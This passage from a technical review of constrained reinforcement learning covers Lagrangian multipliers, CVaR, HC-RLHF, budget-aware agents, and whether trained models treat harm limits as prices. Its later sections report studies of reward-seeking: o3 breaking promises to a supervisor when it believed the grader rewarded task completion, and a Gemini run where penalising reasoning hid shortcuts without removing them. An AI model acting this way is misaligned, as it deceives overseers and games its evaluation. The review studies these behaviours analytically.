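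For a fixed t, the expression in brackets is an ordinary expected cost, so a multiplier can be applied to it. With a multiplier of λ, the robot loses λ/β points of reward for each unit of cost above t and none for the units below it. With β at 5 percent and λ at 1, each hazard step after the 60th reduces the reward by 20 points. The algorithm also has to search for the best t, which shifts as the policy improves. According to *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, this relaxation is exact if Slater's condition holds for every t in some interval around the best one.

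That result applies CVaR to single steps instead of whole episodes. Each of this robot's steps costs 0 or 1, and 2.18 percent of them cost 1, so the worst 5 percent of steps average 0.436 whether the hazard steps are spread evenly or concentrated in a few disastrous episodes. For costs like these, a per-step CVaR limit is just a rescaled limit on the average. It is more useful when steps vary in severity, from a light scrape to a crash at full speed. To limit the episodes with 400 hazard steps, the designer has to apply CVaR to the episode's total cost and give the policy the cost so far as an input.

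### Fine-tuning with a cap on degraded examples

Entesari and Fazlyab use a chance constraint to keep a chatbot safe while it learns a new task. Such fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even if the new data are harmless. They keep a set of prompts with prewritten safe answers and measure how far fine-tuning degrades each one:

Δ_i = log π₀(y_i|x_i) − log π(y_i|x_i),

where π₀ is the model before fine-tuning. A degradation of 0.1 means that the safe answer has become about 10 percent less probable. At most 5 percent of the examples may degrade by more than 0.1.

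Gradient training can't use a count of degraded examples directly, because the count stays flat until an example crosses the threshold and then jumps. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a ramp, max(0, 1 + 10(Δ_i − 0.1)). For each example, the ramp is at least as large as the 0 or 1 that the example adds to the count, so if the ramp averages at most 0.05, at most 5 percent of examples are degraded.

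With these settings, the ramp simplifies to 10 · max(0, Δ_i), so the training constraint limits the average rectified degradation to 0.005. Setting t = 0 in the CVaR formula shows that this limit also keeps the average degradation over the worst 5 percent of examples at or below 0.1, which is stricter than the chance constraint.

The method doesn't learn a price over many rounds. It computes a new one at every step. Let g be the average of the ramp minus 5 percent, and let L be the loss on the new task. Ordinary training would move the weights in the direction −∇L. Entesari and Fazlyab choose the closest direction v for which ∇g·v ≤ −κg, where κ is a positive constant. The solution is

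v = −∇L − λ∇g, with λ = max(0, (κg − ∇g·∇L)/‖∇g‖²).

If the ordinary step would raise g at a rate of 2 and the condition allows a rate of 0.5, the correction removes the other 1.5. If the ordinary step already meets the condition, λ is zero. This λ doesn't depend on earlier steps, so past violations can't leave it too high. In the experiments, κ is the inverse of the learning rate, so a plain gradient step may use up all the remaining room under the limit but not exceed it, as estimated from the gradient.

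The guarantee that training stays within the limit assumes exact gradients. The experiments estimated them from batches of 10 safety examples, and a batch of that size has a 60 percent chance of containing none of the worst 5 percent of examples. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a safety margin to g to allow for estimation errors.

They tested the method on open models that they had first trained on 5,000 safe answers. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, half of them from the new task and half of them harmful questions with harmful answers. Finally, a classifier rated the model's responses to 700 harmful prompts. These are the results when the new task was grade-school math:

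| Model and training | Harmful responses | Math problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B, before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, corrected steps | 36.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, before fine-tuning | 54.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, ordinary fine-tuning | 68.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, corrected steps | 54.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before fine-tuning | 78.6% | 17.5% |
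| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 89.4% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, corrected steps | 79.4% | 26.8% |

The corrected steps kept harm close to its level before fine-tuning, but they greatly reduced math performance on the smaller Qwen model. On two easier tasks, judging whether a text is positive or negative and sorting news by topic, harm also stayed near that level and accuracy was between 90 and 99 percent.

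However, Llama already gave harmful responses to 79 percent of the prompts before the attack began. The preliminary training on safe answers had even raised this rate from 55 percent, and it had also raised the larger Qwen model's rate, which started at 43 percent. A limit on degradation preserves whatever safety the reference model has, so it can't make an unsafe reference model safe.

Entesari and Fazlyab also solved the same constrained problem with a learned multiplier, but only on the smaller Qwen model. Accuracy differed by less than 2 percentage points on all three tasks. The multiplier version gave harmful responses more often after training on news (34.6 percent against 32.4) and math (38.0 against 30.3), and slightly less often after training on sentiment (31.1 against 31.7). The difference for news is about as large as the variation between runs in the main experiment. In the math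 comparison, both versions solved fewer problems than the model had before fine-tuning. The evidence for correcting each step instead of learning a multiplier is therefore still weak, and the correction doubles the time per training step.

### The whole distribution of costs

Stochastic dominance compares a policy's costs with those of a reference policy at every level. Let Q(q) be the quantile function, which gives the cost that a share q of outcomes does not exceed. The new policy's costs are stochastically smaller if

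Q_π(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q between 0 and 1.

The new policy then exceeds any given cost threshold no more often than the reference does. Suppose retraining gives the robot a cost of 12 in 95 percent of episodes and 30 in the other 5 percent. Its average cost falls from 21.8 to 12.9, and the average of its worst 5 percent falls from 196 to 30. It still fails the dominance test because its ordinary episodes now cost 12 instead of 10, a trade few designers would object to. The test also only compares a policy with the reference, so a policy can pass and still be dangerous if the reference is dangerous.

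Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, bring this idea to language models with a method called RAD (risk-sensitive alignment via dominance). They loosen the test by adding up the improvements over all quantiles and requiring the total to reach some κ:

∫ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q)) dq ≥ κ.

Quantiles at which the new policy is worse count as zero. For the retrained robot, the improvements add up to 10.7 and the deteriorations to 1.8. With κ at 10, the robot passes even though 90 percent of its episodes have become more costly. Its average cost falls by 8.9, the improvements minus the deteriorations. Because the condition ignores the deteriorations, it doesn't guarantee even a lower average. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the condition doesn't certify dominance, but they report that the deteriorations typically shrink toward zero as training converges.

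A multiplier enforces the condition by penalizing the shortfall from κ. The resulting gradient credits a response for every quantile that its cost stays below, so the credit for a less harmful response depends on its rank among the model's current responses. Weighting the quantiles can shift this credit toward the highest-cost responses. Equal weights correspond to the average cost, and weighting only the worst tenth corresponds to CVaR.

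Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with several weightings, using κ = 10 and three random seeds for each. They compared the results with Safe RLHF at a limit of −10, which matches κ = 10 because the starting model's average cost was about 0. They used their own cost model to classify responses as safe or unsafe. They then used GPT-4o-mini to compare responses to adversarial HarmBench prompts that they had not used in training.

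| Method | Safe responses | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | More harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, worst tenth only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Comparing whole distributions gave no benefit by itself, since the version with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF. The gains came from putting more weight on high-cost responses. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but fewer unsafe responses, which is the reverse of safety compensation. It was also less helpful according to the reward model, while the power and exponential versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

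The HarmBench results are less certain. About half of the comparisons for the last three versions were ties, and for the CVaR version the gap between wins and losses was smaller than the variation between seeds. GPT-4o-mini also did not clearly separate harmlessness from helpfulness in the LARA experiments.

### Every episode

The strictest limit on total cost allows no exceptions:

C ≤ d in every episode.

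The robot's worst episode has a cost of 400, which exceeds the limit of d = 25. A multiplier can make the penalty for exceeding the limit outweigh the reward, but a randomized policy or an unpredictable environment can still push some episodes over it. A designer can guarantee the limit by tracking the cost during each episode and blocking any action that would push the total above d.

In *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026) combine blocking with multipliers in a simulated mobile network. Three base stations serve 20 users over 10,000 time slots. Each station has enough energy to be active in 60 percent of the slots, and each user may switch stations in at most 1.5 percent of the slots. The stations and users are separate learning agents that share a reward for fast and fair service.

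During training, each of the 23 budgets has its own multiplier, which stays constant within an episode and changes afterward according to the measured use. Nothing is blocked at this stage, so that the agents can learn from violations. After training, the controller turns a station off when its remaining energy won't last another slot, and a user who has no switches left can only request the station that served them last. No budget can then fall below zero, whatever policy the agents learned and whatever happens in the network.

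When Jeong and colleagues also ran the trained policies without blocking, at least 96 percent of episodes exceeded a budget under every learning method they tried. A policy can meet every limit on average and still produce a figure this high, because it will exceed each limit in some episodes and one violation among 23 budgets is enough. If violations of different budgets were independent, each budget would need to be exceeded in only 13 percent of episodes to produce that figure.

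Multipliers are still useful when blocking enforces the limit, because agents trained with them learn to make the budgets last. A simple rule that always chose the strongest signal used its energy early, and blocking then left the network with no active station in 40 percent of slots. For policies trained with multipliers, this share was between 5 and 14 percent.

Jeong and colleagues compared multipliers with virtual queues, which set a new price in every slot:

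Z ← max(0, Z + use − allowance).

This is the same kind of running debt that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues gave their monitoring agent. Agents trained with queues needed 10 training episodes, compared with 30 to 70 for agents trained with multipliers. But every queue starts an episode at zero and takes time to build up. When episodes lasted only 2,000 slots, the queue-based policies left the network without an active station in 16 to 19 percent of slots, compared with 3 to 5 percent for the multiplier-based ones. Multiplying the energy price by 8 reduced the better queue-based result from 16 to 8 percent.

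Blocking works here because the amount each action adds toward the limit is known in advance, and the controller can always choose an action that adds nothing, such as turning a station off. A robot sliding toward a hazard may have no such action left. A chatbot can always refuse, but the system has to score a response before sending it, and a harmful response that the cost model scores as harmless will get through.

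### Every state

A limit on every state protects against a different kind of averaging. Suppose 80 percent of the robot's episodes start on open floor, where the average cost is 10, and 20 percent start in a narrow passage, where it is 85. The overall average is exactly 25. A state-wise limit requires

J_C(π, s) ≤ d for every state s,

where J_C(π, s) is the expected cost from state s onward. The robot now fails in the passage. The limit still averages over luck, so an unlucky episode from a permitted state may cost far more than d.

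Every state gets its own multiplier, which makes the Lagrangian

J_R(π) − E_s[ λ(s) · (J_C(π, s) − d) ].

Each state has its own multiplier, which weights the cost that follows from that state. The multiplier for the passage can rise without making the robot more cautious on open floor, where it has room to spare. For a chatbot the state is the prompt, so each prompt in effect gets its own multiplier, much as each training example does in the work of Hounie and colleagues.

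When there are only a few states, the algorithm can store a multiplier λ(s) for each one in a table. A robot that moves continuously never visits the same state twice, so a second neural network has to estimate λ(s) from the state. The 2026 paper on augmented Lagrangian multiplier networks reports that training such a network with the ordinary update is unstable.

The example shows how instability can arise. The passage exceeds its limit by 60, so its price should rise by 60η, while the open floor is 15 below the limit, so its price should fall by 15η. But when a network updates one price, it also changes the other. If the other price moves by half as much, the price on open floor rises by 15η, and the robot becomes more cautious there even though it is already within the limit. The error reverses when the passage drops below its limit. These errors add to the oscillation that a single multiplier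 already causes. If no policy can get through the passage at a cost of 25, the price there keeps rising and pushes up the prices nearby. The paper addresses this instability with an augmented Lagrangian.

### Allowing for estimation error

Whichever quantity the designer limits, the algorithm usually has to estimate it from a sample, so a model can appear to meet its limit by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for the average cost. Its method, HC-RLHF, splits the prompts into a training set and a set for a final test.

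Training uses a deliberately pessimistic limit:

average cost + K · standard deviation ≤ d.

K depends on the required confidence, the batch size and the number of test prompts. It is also made larger because training reuses the same data and can overfit to it. A multiplier enforces this limit on the average cost plus an allowance for spread. In effect, each response receives an extra penalty that grows with the square of its distance from the average cost. This somewhat reduces the incentive to offset very unsafe responses with very safe ones.

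After training, the model responds to the m test prompts. If s is the standard deviation of the costs, the upper bound on the true average is

average cost + t · s/√m,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution, a standard tool for judging averages of small samples. The method returns the model only if this bound is at most d. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found", and the developer may decide to keep the old model. For example, take 1,000 test responses with a standard deviation of 10, a limit of 0 and a permitted error rate of 10 percent. The margin is about 0.4, so a model with an average cost of −0.5 passes and one with an average of −0.3 does not, although both are below the limit.

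The theorem guarantees that the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, here 10 percent. It assumes that the test prompts are independent draws from the same distribution the model will face in use, and that the sample average is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for large samples. Chittepu and colleagues show how to use Hoeffding's inequality instead of the second assumption when costs have known bounds.

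The guarantee limits an unsafe model's chance of passing to 10 percent, but it doesn't mean that 90 percent of the models that pass are safe. If every candidate were slightly over the limit, up to 10 percent of them could pass, and all of those would be unsafe. The guarantee also holds for only one use of the test data. If a developer retrains after a rejection and tests on the same prompts again, an unsafe model gets another chance to pass by luck. Because the guarantee applies to the average, it doesn't rule out safety compensation.

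In 30 trials with a small Qwen model, 1,000 training prompts and a δ of 10 percent, the method never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the trials were independent, the failure rate would be below about 9.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, which only just supports the guaranteed maximum of 10 percent. Every candidate passed the test, so the trials never showed it rejecting a model.

A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on a Llama model at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, with only one run for each limit. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, and less harmful in 46 and more harmful in 29.

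### Prompts and measurements

A limit checked on one set of prompts may fail on another. Chittepu and colleagues point out that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common later, and that users may rephrase requests to evade detection. Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee doesn't cover such shifts, and that even extending it from a sample of prompts to the population it was drawn from would take further analysis. The share of degraded examples, the CVaR and the quantiles also depend on the mix of prompts. Tail estimates are especially fragile because they rest on a few percent of the data. The blocking rule in the mobile network avoids this problem because it counts the cost as it arises instead of predicting it from a sample.

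None of the methods can correct a cost that measures the wrong thing. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on rankings of responses, without the safety marks that Dai and colleagues used to fix the zero point, so its test may establish with high confidence that the average cost is below 0 without establishing that the responses are safe. RAD compares the model with its starting point, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. With rankings alone, each prompt's scores can have a different zero point, and RAD pools the costs of all prompts before comparing quantiles, so an arbitrary shift in one prompt's scores can change which responses count as the worst.

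Entesari and Fazlyab ran into the measurement problem when they applied their corrected steps to a safer version of the smaller Qwen model. Fine-tuning on the sentiment task raised its rate of harmful responses to the test prompts from 20 to 38 percent. They had not adjusted the threshold for the new reference model, which may explain part of the increase. They also conclude that the probabilities of the prewritten answers evidently fail to capture all of the added safety. They propose scoring the model's own responses instead, which would track its behavior more closely but would again depend on the accuracy of a learned scoring model.

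## Whether the trained policy treats the limit as a cost it can trade

People who set a limit on harm usually mean that no gain justifies crossing it. In Lagrangian training, however, a large enough reward outweighs any finite penalty for crossing it. Whether the trained policy would also cross the limit for a large enough reward depends on which of three claims is true.

The weakest claim is that the training objective trades cost for reward. This is true by construction, because J_R − λJ_C rises whenever a change to the policy adds more reward than λ times the cost it adds. A stronger claim is that the finished policy behaves as if it weighed reward against cost at some rate, so that it crosses the limit more often when crossing yields more reward. The strongest claim is that the network represents the trade, meaning it computes something like an expected reward and an expected cost and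 compares them. A policy can behave as if it made this comparison without making it, because it may have learned hundreds of separate habits, such as refusing some kinds of request and answering others, that together produce the same behavior.

Any limit on an average allows this trade, with or without a multiplier, because the best policy under such a limit incurs cost where doing so earns the most reward. CPO, for example, carries no multiplier from one update to the next but is designed to find the same policy.

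### A violation that pays more

The exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how a chatbot would trade cost against reward. Suppose the model can refuse a request or comply with it. Refusing has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1, while complying has a reward of R and a cost of 2. The Lagrange multiplier λ is 1.5, β is 1, and the starting model is equally likely to refuse or comply.

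After the charge for cost, refusing scores 1.5 and complying scores R − 3. The model therefore complies with probability σ(R − 4.5):

| Reward for complying (R) | Cost of complying | Probability of complying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 37.8% |
| 6 | 2 | 81.8% |
| 8 | 2 | 97.1% |

The answer is equally harmful in every row, and only its usefulness changes. A rule that excluded every response with a cost above 0 would give the answer a probability of zero in all five rows.

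This model can still meet its limit. Suppose R is 6 for slightly less than 35 percent of requests and 2 for the rest. The model then complies with a third of all requests. Its average cost is exactly 0, which meets a limit of 0, and 1.5 is the correct price. About 85 percent of its harmful answers are to requests where R is 6.

Raising the price λ only raises the value of R above which the model is more likely to comply than refuse. That value is 3λ. To keep the probability of complying at 7.6 percent when R is 6, the price would have to be 2.83.

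A weaker KL penalty makes the change more abrupt. With β at 0.1, the model complies less than 1 percent of the time at R = 4 and more than 99 percent of the time at R = 5. Testers who tried only requests with R below 4 could easily conclude that it never complies.

### Side constraints, sanctions and prices

The philosopher Robert Nozick drew a similar distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated rights as side constraints, which rule out certain actions whatever goal the agent is pursuing. He contrasted this with minimizing the total number of violations, which would permit violating one person's rights to prevent several violations by others. A limit on average cost is more permissive than either view, since it allows a violation in return for reward even if it prevents no other violations. Nozick left open whether a side constraint may be violated to avert a catastrophe.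 A policy that committed violations only when the stakes were extreme could therefore still resemble a side constraint, but the chatbot in the example commits them over an ordinary range of rewards.

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the law and economics scholar Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which people pay to do something the law permits, from a sanction, which punishes them for doing what it forbids. A sanction makes the cost of an action jump at the legal boundary, so most people stay just inside it and hardly change their behavior if the size of the sanction changes somewhat. A price creates no such jump, so people adjust their behavior when it changes.

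In Lagrangian training, the designer sets a standard, as a lawmaker does when creating a sanction, but the policy faces a price on each unit of cost. In Safe RLHF, raising a response's cost from −0.1 to 0.1 lowers its score by as much as raising it from −2.1 to −1.9, although only the first change makes a safe response unsafe.

### Agents that work to a budget

A designer can also apply a multiplier to crossing the limit, which restores the jump. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, compared this reward with others for agents that have to finish a task within a budget. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Some agents ran errands in AppWorld by writing code that operates simulated apps, and others moved through BabyAI, a text-based grid world.

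In AppWorld the budget limited steps, requests to the apps, or tokens (the word fragments a model writes), and in BabyAI it limited turns. Each agent had a budget for only one kind of resource and trained on six budget sizes. The prompt stated the total budget, and the agent was told how much was left after every turn.

The constraint allowed overspending in at most 5 percent of episodes at each budget size. Each size had its own multiplier Λ, a learned price, so staying within a generous budget could not offset overspending a tight one. A success earned 1 point, a failure earned 0, and overspending by any amount subtracted Λ. After each batch, the Λ for each budget size rose in proportion to p − 0.05, where p was the share of episodes at that size that had overspent.

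By complementary slackness, if the price settles at a positive value below its cap, p must be exactly 5 percent. The agent then uses its whole allowance, and it earns the most by overspending on tasks where the extra resources are most likely to turn failure into success.

The 5 percent figure is derived from the update rule, not measured. Lamb and colleagues do not claim that training converges or that the agents meet the constraint. In the runs with the larger model, one update could raise the price by up to 0.057 but lower it by at most 0.003. A price that had reached its cap of 1 could therefore fall by at most 0.36 over 120 updates, even if the agent never exceeded the limit again.

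The cap itself guarantees that some violations are worth their price. Lamb and colleagues chose it so that a success over budget never scores below a failure within it. Other rewards rank these outcomes differently:

| Outcome | Learned price | No credit over budget | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within budget | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failure within budget | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success over budget | 1 − Λ | 0 | −1 |
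| Failure over budget | −Λ | 0 | −1 |
| Average gap to the best method | 7.46 points | 3.33 points | 6.00 points |

The last row covers successes within budget, averaged over eight combinations of model, environment and resource. The gap is in percentage points, and smaller is better.

With the fixed penalty, no success can make up for overspending. Agents trained with it generally stayed within budget most often, but they completed fewer tasks within budget than agents trained with the no-credit rule. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty made agents hesitant near the boundary. An agent can still gamble under the fixed penalty, since it gains on average by continuing whenever it is more likely to succeed within the budget than to exceed it.

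The learned price did worst of the three. The training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same task with the same budget. If all eight overspend, the same price applies to each and cancels out of the comparison, so even a high price has no effect on what the agent learns. Adding a penalty that grew with the amount of overspending solved this problem and reduced the gap to 2.92 points, the smallest of any method.

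The measurements show agents treating the budget as an allowance. Agents trained with rewards that depended on the budget generally used more steps and tokens when the prompt allowed more, especially on hard tasks. An agent trained only to succeed used about the same amount whatever the budget. The budget-trained agents also made more app requests per step when they had fewer steps, about 1.9 with 10 steps compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. Much of this behavior carried over to budget sizes they had not trained on and to a different set of personal-assistant tasks.

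Requests to apps were an exception. Agents with a budget for these requests made many more of them on hard tasks, but the number hardly changed when the budget grew. Agents therefore do not always treat a limit as an amount to use up.

None of this tests whether agents would overspend more for a larger reward, because every success was worth 1 point. The agents' written reasoning does not reveal a price either. One agent with seven turns worked out that its route would take at most five, and finished in four. It knew its budget from the prompt, but no prompt included the price of exceeding the budget.

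Lamb and colleagues concede that a strict budget still needs an external cutoff. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, built this kind of cutoff as a check on agents that pay for each use of an outside tool. Before every purchase, another model simulates the rest of the agent's plan. The check divides each tool's price by its estimated chance of giving the agent what it needs, so a tool that costs 2 and works half of the time counts as 4. If the plan's total, adjusted for a chosen tolerance of risk, exceeds the remaining money, the check blocks the purchase and shows the agent the plan that would have overspent. It also blocks anything the agent can't afford at that moment, and this rule makes the budget strict. Neither decision depends on the value of the answer, so the check works as a side constraint even if the agent itself doesn't treat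 the budget as one.

### Vouchers for unhappy customers

For some limits, the designer wants the policy to trade. A food delivery company that gives unhappy customers vouchers, for example, wants to spend them where they do the most good. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained customer service agents for this task at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, with a limit of 30 percent on the share of conversations that end in a voucher.

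A language model played the customers, using profiles drawn from real business data. Some cooperated, and others refused to give details or insisted on a refund. Each simulated customer gave a satisfaction score at the end of the conversation. The agent's reward combined that score with another model's rating of each turn, and issuing a voucher subtracted λ from it. A PID controller adjusted λ based on the average voucher rate. So a voucher was worth issuing only when it was likely to add more than λ to the rest of the reward.

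Gao and colleagues tested the agents three times on 80 simulated customers, with a harder and an easier mix of profiles. The satisfaction scale ran from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Vouchers, harder mix | Satisfaction | Vouchers, easier mix | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, instructions only | 70.0% | 1.91 | 70.4% | 2.12 |
| 7-billion-parameter agent, learned price | 30.8% | 2.74 | 34.6% | 2.82 |
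| 14-billion-parameter agent, learned price | 27.5% | 3.05 | 28.7% | 3.21 |

The larger agent used nearly all of its allowance without exceeding it, while the smaller one went over in both tests. Both had more satisfied customers than GPT-4.1, which gave out more than twice as many vouchers.

Gao and colleagues also varied the price for the smaller agent on the harder mix. With no price, the agent issued vouchers in 38.8 percent of conversations. With a fixed price, the rate fell to 24.6 percent and satisfaction fell to 2.52, the lowest of the versions they compared for cost control. With a learned price but no PID controller, the voucher rate ended at 34.5 percent.

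These results only roughly fit the idea that the agent treats the limit as a cost it can trade. An agent that fully maximized its reward at a price of zero would earn at least as much reward as one penalized for vouchers. But the agent with no price scored 2.60 on satisfaction, below the 2.74 of the agent with a learned price. The reward also included ratings of individual turns, which may explain part of the difference. Incomplete training could also produce it.

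A voucher rate near 30 percent also doesn't show that the agent chose its cases well, since issuing vouchers at random could produce the same rate. The choices look sensible in the conversations Gao and colleagues published. In one, the agent asked a customer with a cold crepe for a photo and the time of the meal before giving a small voucher. In another, a customer only wanted the restaurant to hear about a cold pudding and got no voucher. But these are selected examples, and the company's written procedures may have guided the agents as much as any learned price did.

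### After the multiplier is gone

After training, developers normally keep the policy's weights and discard the multiplier λ, so the finished system stores no explicit penalty for harm. The monitoring agent of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues is an exception because it keeps updating its multipliers while in use.

The missing multiplier is a reason to doubt that an ordinary policy represents a price, but it does not make the policy's behavior any safer. Suppose that after the chatbot in the earlier example is deployed, the share of requests with R = 6 rises from about 35 to 60 percent. During training, λ would have climbed to about 1.95 and brought the average cost back to 0. After deployment, nothing adjusts λ, so if the model keeps answering each kind of request as before, its average cost rises to 0.56.

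This assumes that training has made the model respond to R, which Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives a reason to doubt. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and that the trained system need not aim for reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite him for the point that a model can consistently earn high reward without any internal concept of reward.

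On this view, a penalty for harm could teach a model to refuse requests for weapons. The training objective would allow an exception for very useful answers, but the model might never learn to make one. Its flat refusal would then work like a side constraint, even though a penalty produced it.

In the example, training would favor such a refusal if harmful answers never earned much reward. With β at 1, a model that always refuses falls only 0.08 points short of the best score on a request with R = 2, so it has little to gain from distinguishing between harmful answers. On a request with R = 6 it falls 1.70 points short, so training that includes such requests pushes the model to notice which harmful answers earn a lot.

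The model also learns only from the answers it produces. With β at 0.1, the best policy complies with a request at R = 2 about once in 70 billion attempts. Once a model gets close to this policy, it will in practice never comply with such a request again, so it learns nothing more about the reward for complying.

Turner's argument therefore shows that a flat refusal is possible, and the training data affect how likely it is. Safe RLHF ranks helpfulness separately from harmlessness, so a thorough answer to a dangerous request could earn a high reward. Training on such prompts makes a model more likely to respond to the stakes than training on prompts where harmful answers are also useless.

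### Models that learn to please their grader

Some models appear to act on beliefs about how training scores them. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this in OpenAI's o3 by comparing versions saved at different points of one reinforcement learning run, which was designed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

They took two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

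An early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completing the task, and 24 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. On 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions also tended to follow the grader's style preferences more, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, behavior changed comparatively little over the run.

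For the late version, the promise clearly did not work as a side constraint. Whether the model kept the promise depended largely on what it predicted would earn reward. A model like this, trained under a limit, might respect the limit only while it predicted that violations would lose more reward than they gained.

The evidence is mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues themselves say that reward-seeking can appear in one kind of task and not in another.

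Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a simplified mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can win out even if it is very rare at first, provided the training tasks are diverse enough. Working out what the grader rewards helps with every task, unlike a narrow habit such as refusing requests for weapons, which helps with only some.

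A penalty can also change what a model writes more than what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the model used terms related to shortcuts 61 percent less often by the end, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a similar run that hid the reasoning from the grading process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

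A cost model that scores a chatbot's text could have the same effect, since the measured cost could fall because the chatbot has stopped writing what the cost model detects. Google's result also means that written reasoning is a poor guide to whether a policy represents a trade, at least if training has put pressure on that reasoning.

These studies show that reinforcement learning can produce models that act on beliefs about reward, and that a penalty can hide a behavior without removing it. None of them tested training with a multiplier, so they don't show how often either happens under a learned penalty for harm.

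### How to test for a price

The direct test would be to train a model under a limit, freeze it, and then make violations more rewarding while keeping their cost the same. None of the experiments described here does this. Lamb and colleagues varied the limit, Gao and colleagues varied the customers and how they set the price, and Højmark and colleagues varied what the model believed about its grader.

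The exponential formula predicts what such a test would find if the policy had learned a price. For a choice between complying and refusing, the formula gives

log(odds of complying) = log(starting odds) + (ΔR − λΔC)/β,

where ΔR and ΔC are the differences in reward and cost between the two responses. One more point of reward for complying should raise the log-odds by 1/β, and one more point of cost should lower them by λ/β. Dividing the second effect by the first gives the price implied by the model's behavior. The experimenters could compare this with the value of λ at the end of training. A model that had learned a flat refusal would respond to cost, or at least to the kind of request, but not to reward.

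Trained networks only approximate the formula, so the two effects may not exactly match the predicted sizes. A useful comparison would be a model trained to imitate refusals, without any reward or multiplier. If it also refused less often when answers became more useful, the multiplier would not be needed to explain that behavior.

The experimenters would have to change the request itself so that the reward model scores a harmful answer higher while the cost model scores it the same. Telling the model that compliance now earns more reward could mislead the experimenters. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognize a stated grader preference as a test and choose the answer they think the evaluators want, so the researchers used training documents instead.

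The test would also need requests with higher rewards than any in the training data. A learned price and a set of learned habits can produce the same answers within the training range but may produce different ones beyond it, and a developer can't tell from the training results which the model will follow there.
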